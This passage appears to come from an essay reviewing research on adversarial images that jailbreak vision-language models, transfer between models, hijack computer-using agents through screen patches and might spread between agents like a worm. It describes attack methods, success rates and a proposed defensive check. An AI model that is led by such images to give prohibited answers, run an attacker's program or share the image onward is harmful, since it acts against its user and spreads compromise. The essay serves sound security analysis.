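The evidence had changed by October 2026. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed images on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and tested them on two other open models and two commercial ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a prohibited answer.

| Model tested | *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Comparison method |
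|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (used to compute the images) | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.9% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 19.7% |

For the open models, the comparison is FORCE, another transfer attack from 2026. FORCE did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on one team's technique. Without any attack, each open model gave prohibited answers to only 5% or 6% of the requests. For the commercial models, the comparison is FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as readable text.

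The method starts with two images that jailbreak the source model. The researchers then look for a curve between them along which every image also works. In one test, all 21 images sampled from such a curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight line between the same two. The attacker can then search many working images for one that also works on other models.

Zhang and colleagues choose within that range by training two small classifiers for each target model. One predicts whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. The classifiers learn from the target's recorded responses, so the attacker must be able to query the target but doesn't need its parameters. Removing either classifier lowered the success rate on the two open targets to between 39% and 56%, but did not lower it on the source model.

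This explains part of the difference from 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues tested images on models the attack had no information about, whereas Zhang and colleagues used feedback from each target. But even without one classifier, the newer images transferred far better than the 2024 images. The earlier finding is no longer a good reason to think a closed model is safe from images computed elsewhere.

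The averages also combine requests of very different seriousness. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests for financial advice but only 21% of requests about illegal activity. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 66% and 30%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 was the judge in these experiments, not a target.

### What an infectious image would still need

An infectious image may not transfer between models even if an ordinary jailbreak does. Zhang and colleagues asked each model an isolated harmful question and counted any prohibited answer as a success. But an infectious image has to make agents produce one particular sentence when nobody has asked them for anything harmful.

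They also made most of their images for one request each, whereas an infectious image has to work across many. In a closer test, they computed a single image for many requests and tried it on 40 new ones. It succeeded on an average of 34 with the source model and 22 with InternVL3.5. One image can therefore affect a second model across many subjects, though the user still asked for something harmful every time.

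Getting a new encoder to retrieve the image may be easier than getting a new model to write the harmful sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured what models write, not which images an encoder retrieves. To be retrieved, an image only needs a vector similar to the query's, and Zhao and colleagues had already used public encoders to compute images that changed how other models described them.

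An image might therefore spread through agents whose models it can't jailbreak. Those agents would show nothing unusual but would pass the image to vulnerable agents. Testing this would require a population in which the attacker had no access to some of the models or encoders.

### Images that hijack computer-using agents

Aichberger and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, which people already use. The agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser marks the buttons, text and pictures on it. A model reads the marked screenshot and the user's request, then writes a short program that moves the mouse, types or opens files.

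The attacker controls only part of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or a desktop background. Aichberger and colleagues altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen so that the model would write the attacker's program instead of its own. They used two programs, one that exhausts the computer's memory and one that opens a pornographic website. They ran the experiments in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, with agents based on Llama 3.2 Vision.

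A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then computed patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together and tested them on new requests and screenshots. These patches worked every time when the model always chose its most probable next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose more randomly.

With a different screen parser, success dropped to 40–98% in the more predictable setting and 24–71% in the more random one. The patch also had to work after being shrunk with the rest of the screenshot, so the researchers accounted for the shrinking when they computed it.

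In the most realistic test, the researchers asked an agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, a social media site. The agent had to open a browser and find the site, which took up to ten steps, before the researchers placed the patch on its screen. On new page layouts, with the agent again set to choose the most predictable words, one program ran 67% of the time and the other 42%. The researchers added the patch directly to the screenshots, so the test did not include any compression by the site. They also assumed that the malicious post came first in the feed.

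These agents differ from the simulated ones in ways that matter for spread.

| | Chat simulation | Computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| How the picture arrives | Another agent sends the file | It appears on the screen |
| What the model sees | The whole picture | A patch within a shrunken screenshot |
| What the agent remembers | An album of recent pictures | Text about its earlier steps |
| Why the picture comes up again | Similarity to the agent's plan | A website or desktop displays it again |
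| Spread between agents | Shown in simulations | Proposed |

Storing memories as text removes the central mechanism of the infectious jailbreak, because the agent has no album from which to retrieve the picture. But a picture used as the desktop background may appear in screenshot after screenshot, so it can keep affecting an agent that never stores it.

### Could a shared post spread from agent to agent?

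Aichberger and colleagues say that a patch could make an agent like, comment on or share the post containing it. Other agents might then see the post and share it too. They compare this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Neither of the two programs in their experiments shared anything, so the experiments did not test this kind of spread.

The attack could plausibly spread through a site where agents share posts, because the site would store and copy the image. An agent could share it by pressing a button, without having to reproduce it, and the site's ranking of posts would take the place of retrieval. If the site kept serving the same file, repeated sharing wouldn't make the image less effective.

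The post would spread on its own only if enough agents saw each share. If one agent in ten ran a model that the patch was made for, and the patch worked on half of those, each share would have to reach more than 20 agents, on average, for the number of hijacked agents to grow. People who see the post don't count towards the 20 unless they share it too.

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of systems if agents became as popular as chatbots. That would be serious, but the number of victims would depend on how widely the attacker distributed the picture. Each compromised system would spread the attack to almost no others, so it would not grow like an epidemic.

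They suggest a check that could interrupt either kind of attack. A separate program would compare the user's request with the agent's next action without looking at the screen, so the picture couldn't influence it directly. If a user had asked for a summary, the check could stop the agent from sharing a post. They did not test the check, and it would help less when the request already involved sharing.

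### Which deployments come closest to the simulation?

Gu and colleagues are also concerned about systems larger than the one they simulated. They warn that agents on smartphones could form populations of billions, and that robots could pool the pictures from their cameras in factories, vehicles or disaster zones. They also anticipate attacks on agents that read screens, and suggest that an altered app icon might lead such an agent to delete files.

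Several existing systems each have some, but not all, of what the attack needs. Gu and colleagues point to AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of agents, which people have used with GPT-4V and LLaVA. The memory systems in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* kept altered pictures that agents later retrieved, so the simulation is not the only system with some kind of album. Ma and colleagues infected agents that ran newer open models.

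For the attack to work as it did in the simulation, agents would have to send one another picture files, not just descriptions. The recipients would have to store those files, and their software would have to repeatedly select the infectious one. The attacker would need an image that worked on enough of the agents' models and encoders, and the agents would need enough contact outside their own groups for the image to spread.

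Small changes to the file do less to stop the attack. The infectious image still worked after resizing, flipping and compression when the attacker had planned for them, and Zhang and colleagues report that their images still worked after cropping and blurring. A system that redrew every picture before passing it on would be much harder to infect.

These conditions are not independent, so we can't multiply their chances and conclude that they will almost never hold together. A company that deploys thousands of copies of one agent gives them all the same model, retrieval encoder and rules for storing pictures, so if the design is vulnerable, every copy is too.

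A company that deploys these agents can most easily defend against the attack by restricting access to them. An open network is the easiest for an attacker to join, but its agents are likely to use different models and memory designs, which would slow the infection. A closed system is more uniform, but the attacker would have to get an image into it from outside and might not know which model it runs.

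Phone assistants could be especially vulnerable because millions of devices run the same software and anyone can buy one. If the model ran on the phone itself, a skilled owner might be able to extract its parameters. For the attack to spread, the assistants would still have to exchange pictures directly and retrieve them from memory by similarity. Gu and colleagues suggested phones as a possible setting but did not test the attack on them. Wu and colleagues expect that both the attack and their cure would need changes in systems where agents work differently.
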